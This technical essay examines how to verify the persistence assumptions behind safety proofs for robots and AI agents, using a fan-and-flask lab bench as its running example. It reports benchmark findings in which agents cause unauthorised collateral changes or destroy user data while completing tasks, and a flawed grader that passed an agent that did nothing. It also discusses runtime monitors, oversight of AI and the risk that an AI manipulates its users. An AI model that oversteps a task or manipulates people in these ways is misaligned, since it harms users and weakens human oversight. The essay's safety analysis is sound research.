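This proof still needs one persistence claim, that the fan keeps running while the robot opens the flask. No reading taken before the robot opens the flask can replace that claim, which is false on a hot day in the room with the vapour detector. If the robot took a second reading after opening the flask, it could close the flask quickly, but some fumes would already have escaped.

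The guard can also depend on its own persistence claims. A robot that knows it was alone an hour ago can rely on the door staying open only if it also knows that nobody has come in since. The engineer has replaced a claim about doors with a claim about people, which is worthwhile if the building's entrance is easier to watch than all of its doors.

An unexpected sensor reading contradicts a theory that uses Reiter's axioms, but it need not contradict one whose axioms have guards. De Giacomo and Levesque describe a security robot that closes a door and later finds it open. Since the door would have stayed shut if the robot had been alone, the robot can infer that someone else is in the building. Such an inference can be wrong if the guard omits a possible cause. For example, the engineer might add "nothing else is plugged in" to the fan's guard without stating whether it is true. If the fan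 then stops as the robot opens the flask, the theory implies that something else is plugged in, even if the vapour detector stopped the fan.

### Can a cautious model still be informative?

In the more ambitious versions of the proposal from Dalrymple and colleagues, the world model is a *sound abstraction* of the real world. Leaving probabilities aside, this means that every step the world can take from any real state has a matching transition in the model. The engineer's original model of the bench is unsound because the real fan stops when the pump starts, and the model has no such transition.

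Soundness alone is easy to achieve. The model in which any unlisted fluent may change is sound for the bench's three fluents, but it is useless because the verifier rejects every plan that opens the flask. Researchers disagree about whether a sound model can rule out enough changes to show that a useful plan is safe.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, argued in reply to critics in early 2025 that a model can support a guarantee without predicting an exact value. For example, it might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50, which is enough if nothing dangerous happens below 50.

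The same reasoning works for the circuit. Suppose it can carry 10 amps, the fan draws at most 3 and the pump at most 6. The total is at most 9, so the verifier can conclude that the fan keeps running without knowing exactly what either motor draws. If the engineer knows only that the pump draws at most 8 amps, the total could reach 11. The verifier must then reject the plan, even if this pump actually draws 5. Better measurements would allow more plans to pass. But if someone has plugged in a heater that the model omits, the calculated maximum of 9 amps is wrong. Bounds help only with quantities that the engineer has included in the model but doesn't know precisely.

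Ammann's practical example of a simplified model that was good enough is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The hardest thing to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. The researchers approximated it with three extra springs, and the robot could beat most humans. But occasional errors are tolerable in table tennis, where they only lose points, and Ammann acknowledges that the approximation has no certified limit on its error. The example therefore shows that a simple model can be useful, but not that it can also be sound.

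Ammann also answers Dickson's objection about predicting the effects of a new virus. A guarantee could be based on the much smaller question of whether any of the virus's proteins can help it enter a human cell. Researchers would model each viral protein with each protein on the cell's surface, within a tiny patch of membrane. The test would be deliberately cautious, so it would reject some helpful gene therapies.

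This illustrates how a conservative model can be simpler than an accurate one. However, checking the proteins in pairs seems to assume that several viral proteins cannot do together what none of them can do alone. A similar assumption failed when two motors started at once and their combined surge tripped the breaker. Ammann proposes the test but does not report that anyone has built it.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, one of the critics, attended the workshop where researchers drafted the original proposal and was offered co-authorship. Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that sound models of this kind can be feasible without being vacuous. The main evidence for this view is the lack of a demonstration. Hatfield-Dodds described the programme as vaporware and asked for a working project instead of more papers, even if that meant losing a bet on the matter. A defender replied that less than a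 year had passed since the proposal, that funders were supporting several projects that would test it, and that nobody had promised major results so soon.

The two sides disagree less than the word "risible" suggests. Hatfield-Dodds accepts that the approach suits closed domains that people understand well. Ammann recommends it for domains with a solid scientific basis and without chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and does not expect it to produce safe chatbots. They still disagree about how much those domains matter. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates use closed domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but use the dangers of general AI to argue that guarantees are important. Ammann answers that securing many narrow systems, especially critical software, would remove a large part of the danger.

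People are the hardest thing to model conservatively. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the verifier a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the plan to be safe for all of them. If the set for the colleague in the laboratory contains every behaviour, no useful plan passes, as in the last row of the table of rely conditions. A padlock justifies a smaller set because it limits what the colleague can do. Another critic asked how anyone could build a sound model of human psychology, which would be necessary if an AI system might manipulate the people who use it. It is hard to think of a safeguard that would similarly justify a smaller set of responses to persuasion.

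Ammann's approach restricts what reaches people instead of modelling how they respond. If a verifier confirms that an AI system's answer is the only correct one, the system can choose only between giving that answer and giving none, so it can convey at most one bit of information of its own choosing. This would leave little room for manipulation, but few of the questions people ask have a single correct answer that a verifier could confirm.

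Steve Omohundro, another co-author, suggests a similar restriction for machines that synthesise DNA. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the machine would refuse to make anything else. Unlisted sequences would be forbidden, whereas the usual default treats anything unmentioned as harmless. Nobody would have to predict the effects of an unfamiliar sequence, although the board would still have to be right about those it approves.

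Dalrymple and colleagues also offer a general argument that adequate models must be possible. An AI system dangerous enough to worry about would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that someone could model the world accurately enough to verify such plans. This is some evidence that accurate prediction is possible, but the system could succeed with a model that is right most of the time and that no human can read. A proof of safety needs a model that people can check and that never rules out something that can happen.

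Hatfield-Dodds approves of one part of the proposal, monitoring the system while it runs, but argues that this would be pointless if the guarantee were real. The objection is fair if "guarantee" means that nothing can go wrong. A guarantee relative to a model is weaker, so an engineer could trust it completely and still want a sensor on the fan.

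## Can persistence be given a probability?

A fault budget limits how many persistence claims may fail, and a rely condition limits how they may fail, but neither gives the probability of a failure. A plan's robustness is a probability, but it covers only the effects that the engineer has marked as possible. An engineer who knows that the fan stops unexpectedly about once in a hundred hours may not know which effects to mark. With a probability for each persistence claim and a rule for combining the probabilities, the verifier could report, for example, that a plan is safe with probability at least 0.98, rather than that it is safe if nothing unlisted changes.

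### Facts with a lifetime

Four years before the Yale shooting problem, Drew McDermott proposed in *A Temporal Logic for Reasoning About Processes and Plans* that each fact should have a limited *lifetime*, during which a reasoner may assume the fact is still true unless it can prove that something has ended it. He gives a hot stove a lifetime of 24 hours, because by then somebody will have turned it off or the house will have burnt down. The position of a boulder has a lifetime of scores of years, and the position of a sleeping cat has a lifetime of minutes.

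When the lifetime runs out, the fact may still be true, but the reasoner has no more information about it. Several of McDermott's colleagues wanted to drop lifetimes, since a stove that nobody touches would stay on for longer than a day. McDermott kept them because we often lose information about a system as time passes since we last observed it.

McDermott also saw that a carelessly stated version of the rule would renew itself. Suppose an axiom states that a boulder at some place will stay there for 50 years. After 50 years it is still there, so the axiom applies again, and the boulder stays forever. That may seem harmless for a boulder, but the same rule would absurdly keep a cat in one place forever. McDermott's lifetimes therefore start from an observation or an event, and the reasoner cannot restart them just by inferring that the fact is still true. STRIPS has the fault McDermott was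 avoiding, because it copies fanOn forward at every step and so treats the fact as equally certain after one action or a thousand.

### Belief that decays

A lifetime has an abrupt cut-off. If the fan's lifetime is eight hours, the engineer can rely on it completely after seven hours and 59 minutes but not at all two minutes later. In *Persistence and Probabilistic Projection*, Dean and Kanazawa (1989) replaced the cut-off with a *survivor function*, which gives the probability that a fact is still true after a given time. They credit McDermott with noticing that persistence could be interpreted probabilistically.

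Their complaint about the usual default is that a reasoner has to predict what will end a fact before it can stop relying on it. A commuter who leaves a newspaper on a train can be fairly sure that it will be gone the next time they take that train, but cannot predict who will remove it or when. A survivor function needs no such prediction. The simplest kind is exponential:

P(still true after time t) = e^(−λt)

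If the fan's failure rate λ is 0.01 per hour, the probability that it runs for two hours without stopping is e^(−2λ) = e^(−0.02), or about 0.980.

| Time since the fan was known to be running | Probability that it has kept running |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.998 |
| 2 hours | 0.980 |
| 16 hours | 0.852 |
| 1 week | 0.186 |

This formula accounts for the colleague at the wall switch and for the difference between a robot that continues at once and one that waits until morning. It doesn't account for the shared circuit, because the probability depends on the fluent and the elapsed time but not on what the robot does. Suppose the fan has run for 10,000 hours on days when nobody used the pump, and has stopped unexpectedly 100 times. The rate of 0.01 per hour is then accurate for those days. But for the ten minutes in which the robot starts the pump, the formula gives a probability of 0.998 that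 the fan keeps running, when the true probability is zero. To fix this, the engineer needs a separate probability for the fan when the pump is used, and so has to consider each action again.

Dean and Kanazawa point out that abrupt drops in a recorded survivor function can reveal an event missing from the model. In their example of trucks waiting at a factory, an announcement that the factory will close in 15 minutes might cause several drivers to leave at once. But adding the announcement to the model could count these departures twice, because the drivers' general failure rate may already include them.

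In 1990, Schubert also thought probabilistic methods were promising, because explanation closure offered no uniform way to decide which agents could affect which fluents.

### How long objects stay where they are

Much of the later work comes from robotics. A robot that returns to the same building every day needs a map, and the map is useful only if the objects on it are still there. Rosen, Mason and Leonard introduced the *persistence filter* in *Towards Lifelong Feature-Based Mapping in Semi-Static Environments*. The filter combines a survivor function with readings from an unreliable detector. The probability that an object is still there declines between readings, and each new reading raises or lowers it.

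Suppose the fan is still running with probability 0.98, and an airflow sensor is wrong 20% of the time. If the sensor detects no airflow, the probability falls to about 0.92. Three such readings in quick succession, with independent errors, lower it to about 0.43.

Rosen and colleagues also let the failure rate vary. In an office that closes overnight, for instance, the rate at which objects disappear could be high by day and zero at night. The rate can depend on age as well. Adkins, Ravisankar and Biswas (2026), in *PreSIST*, use a Weibull distribution, in which the probability of surviving for time t is:

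exp[−(t/s)^k]

The number *s* sets the timescale. If k is 1, this is the exponential form, and the risk is the same every hour. If k is greater than 1, the risk grows with age, as it would for the stopper that slowly works loose. With s at ten hours and k at 3, the stopper has a 0.1% chance of coming out in the first hour. If it is still in place after nine hours, it has a 24% chance of coming out in the tenth. With k at 1, both chances would be 9.5%.

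Objects of the same type can need very different curves. A car at a traffic light will probably move within a minute, but a parked car may stay for hours. Adkins and colleagues therefore ask an AI model that can interpret images to estimate, from the surrounding scene, when a quarter of comparable objects would have moved and when three quarters would have. Those two times determine s and k.

*Which Objects Stay?* (Canh, Zhang and Chong, 2026) compared several methods of predicting whether objects persist, using 120 simulated sequences of visits. It measured them by Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, so lower is better. A map that never forgets an object scored 0.179. Because that map always predicts persistence with certainty, its score is also the share of objects that had gone by the next visit. A persistence filter with one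 failure rate for all objects scored 0.097, and the paper's own method, which estimates a rate for each object, scored 0.081.

But on a small real dataset, where people rearranged objects between almost every pair of visits, the rates learned in simulation made the method badly overconfident. Its predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 65 percentage points on average. The engineer can therefore use such a rate only for places where objects move roughly as often as they did where the rate was learned.

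Objects can also come back. *Perpetua* (2025) adds *emergence filters*, which estimate when something will reappear, as when a door that was closed at the weekend is open again on Monday. *Predictive Spatio-Temporal Scene Graphs for Semi-Static Scenes* (2026) extends this method and tests it partly on three weeks of observations in a laboratory. A map only has to show whether the object is there now, but a safety proof for the bench must also rule out that the fan stopped and restarted in between.

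### Adding up the premises

Suppose the engineer now has a failure probability for each persistence claim that a proof uses. Juba (2012), in *Learning implicitly in reasoning in PAC-Semantics*, gives a rule for combining them. Juba notes that frame axioms are not strictly true in the real world but still provide a useful approximation, and calls a statement *(1 − ε)-valid* if it is true in at least a fraction 1 − ε of cases. If premises with error rates ε₁ to εₖ together imply a conclusion, the conclusion is true in at least this fraction of cases:

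1 − (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ)

A proof's conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the premises' separate probabilities of being false (the *union bound*). So the engineer can keep the ordinary proof, which treats inertia as exactly true, and afterwards calculate how much error the approximation might introduce. If a proof needs 200 persistence claims and each fails with probability 0.001, the conclusion holds with probability at least 0.80, provided the other premises are true.

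The actual probability that all 200 claims hold depends on how their failures are related:

| Relation between the failures | Probability that all 200 claims hold |
|---|---|
| No two claims ever fail in the same run | 0.800 |
| The failures are independent | 0.819 |
| All 200 claims fail in the same runs | 0.999 |

Juba proves that nobody can improve on the union bound without knowing more about these relations. As long as no premise follows from the others, each could fail in a separate small share of cases, and the probability that at least one fails would then equal the sum of those shares.

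Dean and Kanazawa assume independence for simplicity and multiply the probabilities of separate facts. That assumption is often false. Nobre, Heckman and colleagues observe in *Online probabilistic change detection in feature-based maps* (2018) that nearby features frequently have similar persistence. When a proof needs every claim to hold, assuming independence is usually cautious if the claims tend to fail together, because the failures are concentrated in fewer runs. The same assumption is dangerous when the proof relies on a backup. If each of two fans fails in one run in a thousand, independence implies that both fail in one run in a million, but if they share a circuit, both might fail in one run in a thousand.

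The union bound also gives the engineer a reason to count only the claims that a proof needs. The 20-step plan in the warehouse involves 19,900 persistence claims. At 0.001 each, their error rates add up to 19.9, so the bound guarantees nothing. The error rates of the 40 claims that can affect safety add up to 0.04, so the probability that all 40 hold is at least 0.96.

The meaning of the 0.001 also matters. If a colleague switches off the fan in one run out of a thousand, a laboratory that runs the plan 1,000 times should expect about one failure. An overloaded circuit would stop the fan either every time or never, so 0.001 can only be the engineer's degree of doubt or the share of benches with that wiring. In that case, the laboratory would probably see no failures in 1,000 runs, but every run could fail.

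In Juba's method, an algorithm uses examples with some of the facts missing to estimate how often a conclusion holds. Nobody has to write down the approximate premises, and the algorithm doesn't list the rules it has learned. This can save a great deal of computation, but an electrician would have no list of claims to check.

### A chance of error at every step

In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues suppose that a proof covers n steps and that the world model is wrong with probability at most ε per step. They conclude that the plan is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n.

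Whether this is correct depends on what "per step" means. Suppose ε limits the chance that the model is wrong at a step, given that it has been right at every earlier step. The probability of getting through all n steps without an error is then a product:

P(no error) = P(no error at step 1) × P(no error at step 2, given none at step 1) × …

Each factor is at least 1 − ε, so the product is at least (1 − ε)^n. This bound doesn't require the steps to be independent. The failure rates in survival analysis are conditional in the same way, since they give the risk that something still going will stop. When the steps are very short, (1 − ε)^n becomes the exponential formula.

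If ε limits only the overall chance of an error at each step, counting every run, the guarantee is just the union bound, 1 − nε. A two-step plan with ε = 0.1 shows the difference. Suppose a colleague visits the laboratory at most once per run and switches off the fan.

| Share of runs | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | fan stops | no new error |
| 10% | no error | fan stops |
| 80% | no error | no error |

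At each step, the model is wrong in exactly 10% of runs. By the formula from Dalrymple and colleagues, it should be right at both steps in at least 0.9², or 81%, of runs, but it is right at both in only 80%. Among the 90% of runs with no error at step 1, the fan stops at step 2 in one ninth, or about 11%, so the conditional chance of error at step 2 is higher than the overall 10%.

The gap is small when nε is small. With ε = 0.001, the two guarantees are 0.819 and 0.80 for 200 steps, but about 0.37 and zero for 1,000 steps. An engineer who takes ε from data should therefore check whether it is the share of all runs that go wrong at a given step or the share of runs still going well that then go wrong. Either way, ε has to cover every part of the model that matters at that step, which may include dozens of persistence claims.

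### Why searching for the best plan makes things worse

All these calculations assume that the failure probability applies to the plan the robot will carry out. But the planner's reason for choosing that plan may be connected with the error.

Suppose 1,000 plans pass verification, and ten of them are unsafe because they rest on a false persistence claim. An engineer who picks a plan at random has a 1% chance of picking an unsafe one. But suppose the other 990 plans include a step in which the robot plugs the pump into a different circuit. The model doesn't include the circuits, so this step has no effect in the model, and the ten unsafe plans are the shortest because they omit it. A planner that returns the shortest plan will then always return an unsafe one.

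Even a limited search has much of this effect. The table shows the results when the planner compares only a random sample of the 1,000 plans and returns the cheapest in the sample.

| Plans compared | Chance that the chosen plan is unsafe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 65% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

A better planner therefore gives a worse result here, even with the same model and verifier, because a false persistence claim makes the plan look more efficient. A missing delete effect often does this, since the planner adds no step to avoid a problem that its model leaves out. If the ten plans looked as efficient as the others on average, choosing the most efficient plan would leave the risk at about 1%.

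Decision analysts call a milder version of this the *optimizer's curse*. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that choosing the option with the best estimate tends to lead to disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. Suppose three plans would each really take ten hours, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one hour. The lowest estimate will average about 9.15 hours, so whoever chooses that plan should expect it to take about 0.85 hours longer than estimated. With 30 plans, the expected disappointment is about two standard deviations, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, which is two hours in this example.

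The curse weakens as the options' true values move further apart, because the expected disappointment falls. This still held after Smith and Winkler issued a 2007 correction replacing some simulation results affected by a programming error. The ten unsafe plans are a harsher case than the three ten-hour plans, because their apparent advantage comes entirely from the error in assessing them. The consequences are also worse, since the flask releases its fumes rather than a job running an hour over.

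For the same reason, an engineer cannot simply take ε from past experience for use in the formula from Dalrymple and colleagues. A value of ε that describes ordinary plans may be far too low for a plan that a powerful search has selected. Juba's bound has the same limitation, because its error rates apply to a fixed distribution of cases, and the search can favour cases that were rare in that distribution.

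The engineer can get a guarantee that holds however the planner searches, but only if each persistence claim is very unlikely to be false. If every persistence claim in the model is true, no plan can rest on a false one. The warehouse model contains 99,500 such claims. For the union bound to guarantee with a probability of 0.99 that all of them are true, the average chance of a claim being false would have to be at most about one in ten million.

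A response that takes less work is to treat a surprisingly good plan as evidence that something is wrong with it. Smith and Winkler's remedy is similar. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, describes it as hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which in effect moves extreme estimates closer to typical values before they are compared. Suppose that, among the 1,000 plans, half of the unsafe ones but only 1% of the safe ones cost less than some amount. About five unsafe plans and ten safe ones then fall below that amount, so a plan this cheap has about a one in three chance of being unsafe, compared with 1% for plans in general. The engineer could reject such plans, or ask an electrician to look first at the persistence claims that let them skip a step.

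## How can the premise be tested before and during execution?

The calculations in the previous section need failure rates, and an engineer who has never watched the pump start with the fan running has no data from which to estimate them. The engineer can collect some data by running the two together in trials before anyone relies on the plan, and the robot can keep checking the results while it works.

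### Comparing the state before and after

The basic test has four steps:

1. Record the value of every fluent that the sensors can observe.
2. Use the model to predict the state after the action.
3. Carry out the action and record every fluent again.
4. Flag every fluent whose value differs from the prediction.

For the pump, a trial with the fan running gives this result:

| | fanOn | pumpOn | flaskOpen |
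|---|---|---|---|
| Before | true | false | false |
| Predicted after | true | true | false |
| Observed after | **false** | true | false |

The comparison flags fanOn. An ordinary test of the pump would look only at whether the pump came on, and it would pass.

A single trial of an action tests its persistence claims for every observed fluent, which in the warehouse model means all 995 claims. However, it tests each claim only for the value the fluent had at the time. If the fan is off when the pump starts and stays off, the trial shows only that the pump doesn't switch the fan on. Two trials, one with all of these fluents true and one with all of them false, would test each claim for both values. They could still miss a change that happens only when some fluents are true and others are false.

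### How many clean trials are enough?

One trial is enough to expose the overloaded circuit, but occasional failures take longer to find. Suppose an action causes an unpredicted change in a fraction p of trials. The chance that n independent trials show no such change is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, the engineer sets that chance to 5%:

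(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

| Trials with no unpredicted change | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A bound of 0.001 therefore requires about 3,000 trials of each action. The warehouse's 100 actions would require 300,000 trials, which would take one robot about seven months at one trial a minute.

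The bound covers an unpredicted change in any observed fluent, so the engineer doesn't have to add up 995 separate bounds for each action. If each action in a 20-step plan has a bound of 0.001, the union bound for the whole plan is 0.02. To be 95% confident in all 20 bounds together, the engineer needs about 6,000 trials of each action. Running the complete plan 3,000 times would lower the whole-plan bound to 0.001 with half as many action executions, but it would provide little evidence about any other plan.

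These bounds apply only to the mix of conditions in the trials. If 30 of the 3,000 trials took place on hot days, when the vapour detector might cut the power, the bound for hot days alone is about 10%. Without any hot-day trials, there would be no bound for hot days. The trials must also be independent. Running 3,000 trials in one afternoon with the heater unplugged provides no more evidence about the heater than running one.

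### Side effects of AI agents

Software suits such comparisons because a program can copy a whole database before and after a task. An early example is AppWorld, a 2024 benchmark in which AI agents use simulated apps for email, payments and shopping. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that AppWorld grades the agents with programmed tests that check how the apps' data changed.

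Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, apply the comparison to every table in copies of four workplace services, including Slack and Google Calendar. Every record the agent adds, deletes or modifies must match a change the task calls for, apart from fields such as timestamps. If the agent makes any other change, it scores zero on that task. This tests the STRIPS assumption that nothing else changes, treating the whole task as one action. Nine language models passed between 29% and 76% of the 224 tasks without documentation, but the scores don't separate side effects from other failures.

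The copies are themselves models of the real services. Pysklo and colleagues leave out internal effects such as notifications, because the agent can't observe them. An agent could therefore pass a task even though the real service would have notified fifty people.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures side effects directly, using 201 email, calendar and support-ticket tasks. It counts any change the user did not authorise as *collateral damage*. Of 2,211 runs by 11 language models, 15.2% caused collateral damage. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, the rate was 12.8%. In many of these cases, the request was ambiguous and the agent guessed when it should have asked. Without the ambiguous tasks, the rate among successful runs falls to 4.1%. Collateral damage was about twice as common when the record in the task was part of a thread or series, or had related records in another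 app, as when it stood alone or the main risk was an outside recipient.

The benchmark checks every change the agent makes, as well as the final state. Comparing only the first and last states would miss a change that a later step reversed, such as a fan that stopped while the flask was open and then restarted.

More recent models can still do damage while completing a task. One task in *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) asks a coding agent to append one file to another and renumber the lines, so that running the script again does not append the same text twice. The agent empties the source file, which meets the request but destroys the user's data. Four leading agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, completed 95% of the 150 tasks on average, but only 37% without causing the harm being tested for. These figures don't show how often agents do damage in ordinary work,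 because Chen and colleagues kept only tasks on which a weaker agent had already caused that harm. Each test also checks for only one particular harm, so it could miss others that a full comparison would flag.

The coding agent emptied the file with an explicit command, whereas the robot never sent the fan a command to stop. But a user who checks only the merged file relies on a similar false assumption, that the source file still has its contents.

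### Effects that the response leaves out

The closest software equivalent of the shared circuit is a business system with automatic rules. In *World of Workflows*, Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a system with more than 4,000 such rules. In one example, an agent assigns a user another piece of equipment. Because the user now has more than three pieces, a rule lowers their security clearance, and a second rule then takes away equipment that needs the higher clearance. The agent receives only a message that the assignment succeeded.

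Gupta and colleagues compared agents that saw only such messages with agents that also saw a log of every change in the database. The four language models they tested completed 2% to 8% of tasks without violating a constraint when they saw only the messages, and 14% to 30% when they also saw the log. Most attempts failed even with the log, so missing information was only part of the problem. Such logs can also be long. The log for one sample operation lists 88 changes across four tables.

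A real system may not provide a log. Gao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds*, point out that a field missing from a tool's response has not necessarily stayed the same. Their system predicts each action's effects and compares the prediction with the response. If a later observation doesn't fit, the system looks for an earlier action that might have caused it, proposes a hidden rule, and tests the rule with further actions in a fresh copy of the environment.

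These trials can correct a plausible guess. In one case, the system guessed that the software automatically raised an asset's recorded cost above a threshold of $10,000. Trials below that amount showed that there was no such threshold and that the software changed the cost when someone created the asset. Gao and colleagues checked the 54 rules that their system had learned with four language models and found 49 fully correct and five partly correct.

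The share of 20 new tasks completed safely rose from 20–35% with plain language models to 65–80%. WorldEvolver, which learned written persistence rules, reached 45–60% in the same tests. Gao and colleagues say it gained less because it records only the changes that appear in tool responses. With 20 tasks, each one counts for five percentage points, so small differences mean little.

The checking program can also have side effects. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose scoring function replays the correct solution in the database and doesn't restore the agent's version afterwards. A separate scoring program that read the database later found the correct solution there, so an agent that changed nothing and only said goodbye passed the database check. The second program depended on a false persistence claim, that scoring a run leaves the database unchanged.

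### Finding gaps from the model's own lists

An engineer can also test a planning model without running anything, by looking for general constraints implicit in its add and delete lists, as Foo, Peppas and Zhang do in *Action Invariants and System Constraints in STRIPS*. Running known plans through the model is a weak test, because the repair experiments showed that a domain can pass every test plan and still contain false persistence claims.

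The method assumes that a fact an action adds and a fact it deletes probably can't be true together. For example, moving a block from another block to the table adds the fact that it is on the table and deletes the fact that it is on the other block. This gives the candidate constraint that no block is ever in both places. If someone then writes an incomplete operator that puts a block on the table but deletes nothing, the constraint can be used to fill in the missing deletion.

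Suppose the laboratory's file also contains an operator for changing from extraction to drying, written by somebody who knew the wiring. It requires fanOn, deletes it and adds pumpOn. The method would propose that the fan and the pump are never both on. The engineer's operator for switching on the pump can break that constraint, so a program could flag that operator. But no operator on the original bench deletes anything, so the method would have no basis for proposing the constraint there.

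The proposals also need checking. For example, the method derives one from the operator for moving a block from one block to another: the source and destination blocks are never both clear. That is true just after the move but false in general, because both blocks can have nothing on them at other times. Observing a single state with both blocks clear would be enough to reject the proposal as a general law.

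### Checking what the rest of the plan needs

Conditions can change after the trials end, so the robot also needs to check facts as it works. The Shakey group built a program for this in the early 1970s. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (1972), store a plan in a *triangle table*, which arranges much the same information as causal links in a grid. Each column is an action that supplies facts, and each row is a later step that needs them. This is a simplified version for the bench, with fanOn again required for opening the flask and at the end:

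| Needed for | From switching on the fan | From switching on the pump | From opening the flask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching on the pump | nothing | | |
| Opening the flask | fanOn | nothing | |
| The end of the plan | fanOn | pumpOn | flaskOpen |

To find what must be true before an action, the program takes that action's row and every row below it, but only the columns for actions already performed. This gives fanOn and pumpOn before the robot opens the flask, and only fanOn before it starts the pump. These sets of conditions are the kernels that the Shakey planner traced back through a plan.

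The robot then looks for the latest point in the plan where every fact in the kernel is true, and continues from there. This lets it skip steps already done and repeat steps that have failed. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) describes PLANEX1, an early program that carried out only the part of a plan still needed for the task.

On the bench, the robot switches on the fan, confirms that it is running and starts the pump. The fan stops. The robot now checks fanOn and pumpOn before opening the flask, finds that fanOn is false, and leaves the flask shut. The check catches the fault even though the robot has no information about the circuit.

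The latest point whose kernel is true is now the beginning of the plan, so the robot tries to switch on the fan again. With the pump running, the fan may not start, and the robot could press the switch forever. Or the fan may start and the pump stop, and the robot then restarts the pump and stops the fan again. The engineer needs to limit the number of attempts and tell the robot to stop with the flask shut.

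The check works only if the robot reads a sensor. If it looks up fanOn in the state that STRIPS computed, it will get the same incorrect value, "true", that the verifier used. The sensor can also be wrong. If each reading is wrong 20% of the time and errors are independent, requiring three readings that all show airflow reduces the chance of missing a stopped fan from 20% to 0.8%, but the robot will then leave the flask closed in about half of the runs in which the fan is working.

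As with the guarded axioms, if the reading is reliable, the proof needs only one persistence claim about the fan, that it keeps running from the reading until the plan ends. A recent reading also helps with slower failures. At the earlier rate of one unexpected stop in a hundred hours, checking the fan one minute before opening the flask rather than two hours before reduces the chance that the fan stops in between from about one in 50 to about one in 6,000.

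### Deriving a monitor from a proof

A triangle table covers facts that are true or false. Many physical systems also involve quantities that change continuously, such as speed or temperature. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, start from the observation that every model of such a system deviates from the real world, so a proof about the model applies only while the system fits it. Their method derives a program that checks the fit:

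1. The engineer models the controller and the physical process, and proves that the model never reaches an unsafe state.
2. The method forms a logical statement that some run of the model leads from the previous measurements to the current ones.
3. It turns this statement, by steps that are themselves proofs, into ordinary arithmetic about the measurements.
4. While the system runs, the monitor substitutes the actual readings. If the result is false, the system switches to a safe fallback.

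Suppose the bench has a waste tank that holds 10 litres, and a controller that sets the inflow every two minutes. If x is the present level, the controller may choose any inflow f up to (10 − x)/2 litres a minute, so the tank can't overflow before the next decision. In the model, the level two minutes later is:

x⁺ = x + 2f

The tank contains 6 litres and the controller sets the inflow to 1 litre a minute, so the predicted level after two minutes is 8 litres. The sensor reads 8.5. The tank is still well below its limit, but water missing from the model must be entering at about a quarter of a litre a minute. At 8.5 litres, the controller's rule would allow up to 0.75 litres a minute. With the extra water, the level could reach 10.5 litres before the next decision. The monitor raises the alarm before that happens, whereas an alarm set to go off at 10 litres would not. A practical monitor would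 allow for some sensor error.

The same idea gives a simple monitor for starting the pump:

pumpOn⁺ ∧ (fanOn⁺ ↔ fanOn) ∧ (flaskOpen⁺ ↔ flaskOpen)

The persistence claims that STRIPS leaves unstated are now conditions that a program can check. When the fan stops, the middle condition is false, and the robot can stop before it opens the flask. This kind of monitor checks every fluent in the model, so it may also stop the robot for a change that doesn't affect the plan. A triangle table avoids these unnecessary stops but may give less warning that the model is wrong.

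In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extend the approach to the program that runs on the machine, and they tested it on ordinary robotics hardware. Safety then depends on whether the physical surroundings behave as the model describes, which verified monitors check during operation. Ammann includes a similar aim in Britain's Safeguarded AI programme. Monitoring software would check whether observations fit the mathematical model and alert people to anomalies that could affect safety.

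### What monitoring can miss

A monitor can flag changes only in what it measures. If the robot checks the fan by measuring the motor's current, it will miss the damper that vibration has shaken shut. An airflow sensor in the duct would catch both the damper and a stopped fan, because it measures the airflow that keeps people safe. Software tests have similar gaps. *VeriEvolve* (2026) reports that its database snapshots don't fully represent some kinds of object and some large tables. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned world models, makes the related point that a model can keep everything needed to predict success at a task and still lose a variable needed to choose a safe action.

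A change can also do harm before anyone detects it. *Planarian* (2026) notes that an AI agent runs commands without human review and may break a live system before its user notices. It proposes saving the system's state regularly so that people can restore it. This works for files and databases, but it can't undo a sent email or a release of solvent fumes.

One way to reduce this problem is to let a complex controller act only while a simpler, trusted backup could still keep the system safe. For the robot at the lab bench, the backup is to stop and leave the flask shut. This is possible only until the robot opens the flask, so the last check has to come before then.

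A check made before the last action can't detect a change during that action, as when solvent vapour triggers the detector and stops the fan. Rehearsing with water would be harmless, but it wouldn't reveal this problem because water gives off no solvent vapour. The robot could instead open the flask slightly, check the fan again, and open the flask fully only if air is still flowing. Some vapour would escape, and the last step would still be unchecked, but less could go wrong during it.

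### Would a real guarantee make monitoring pointless?

The reply to Hatfield-Dodds's objection is that the guarantee holds only relative to the model. This also explains the purpose of a monitor, which is to check whether the steps so far have fitted the model.

The proof also makes the monitor more useful. Without the proof, the engineer could still put a sensor on the fan, but might not know which facts to check or whether checking them was enough. For the waste tank, the proof gives the maximum inflow at which there is still time to react.

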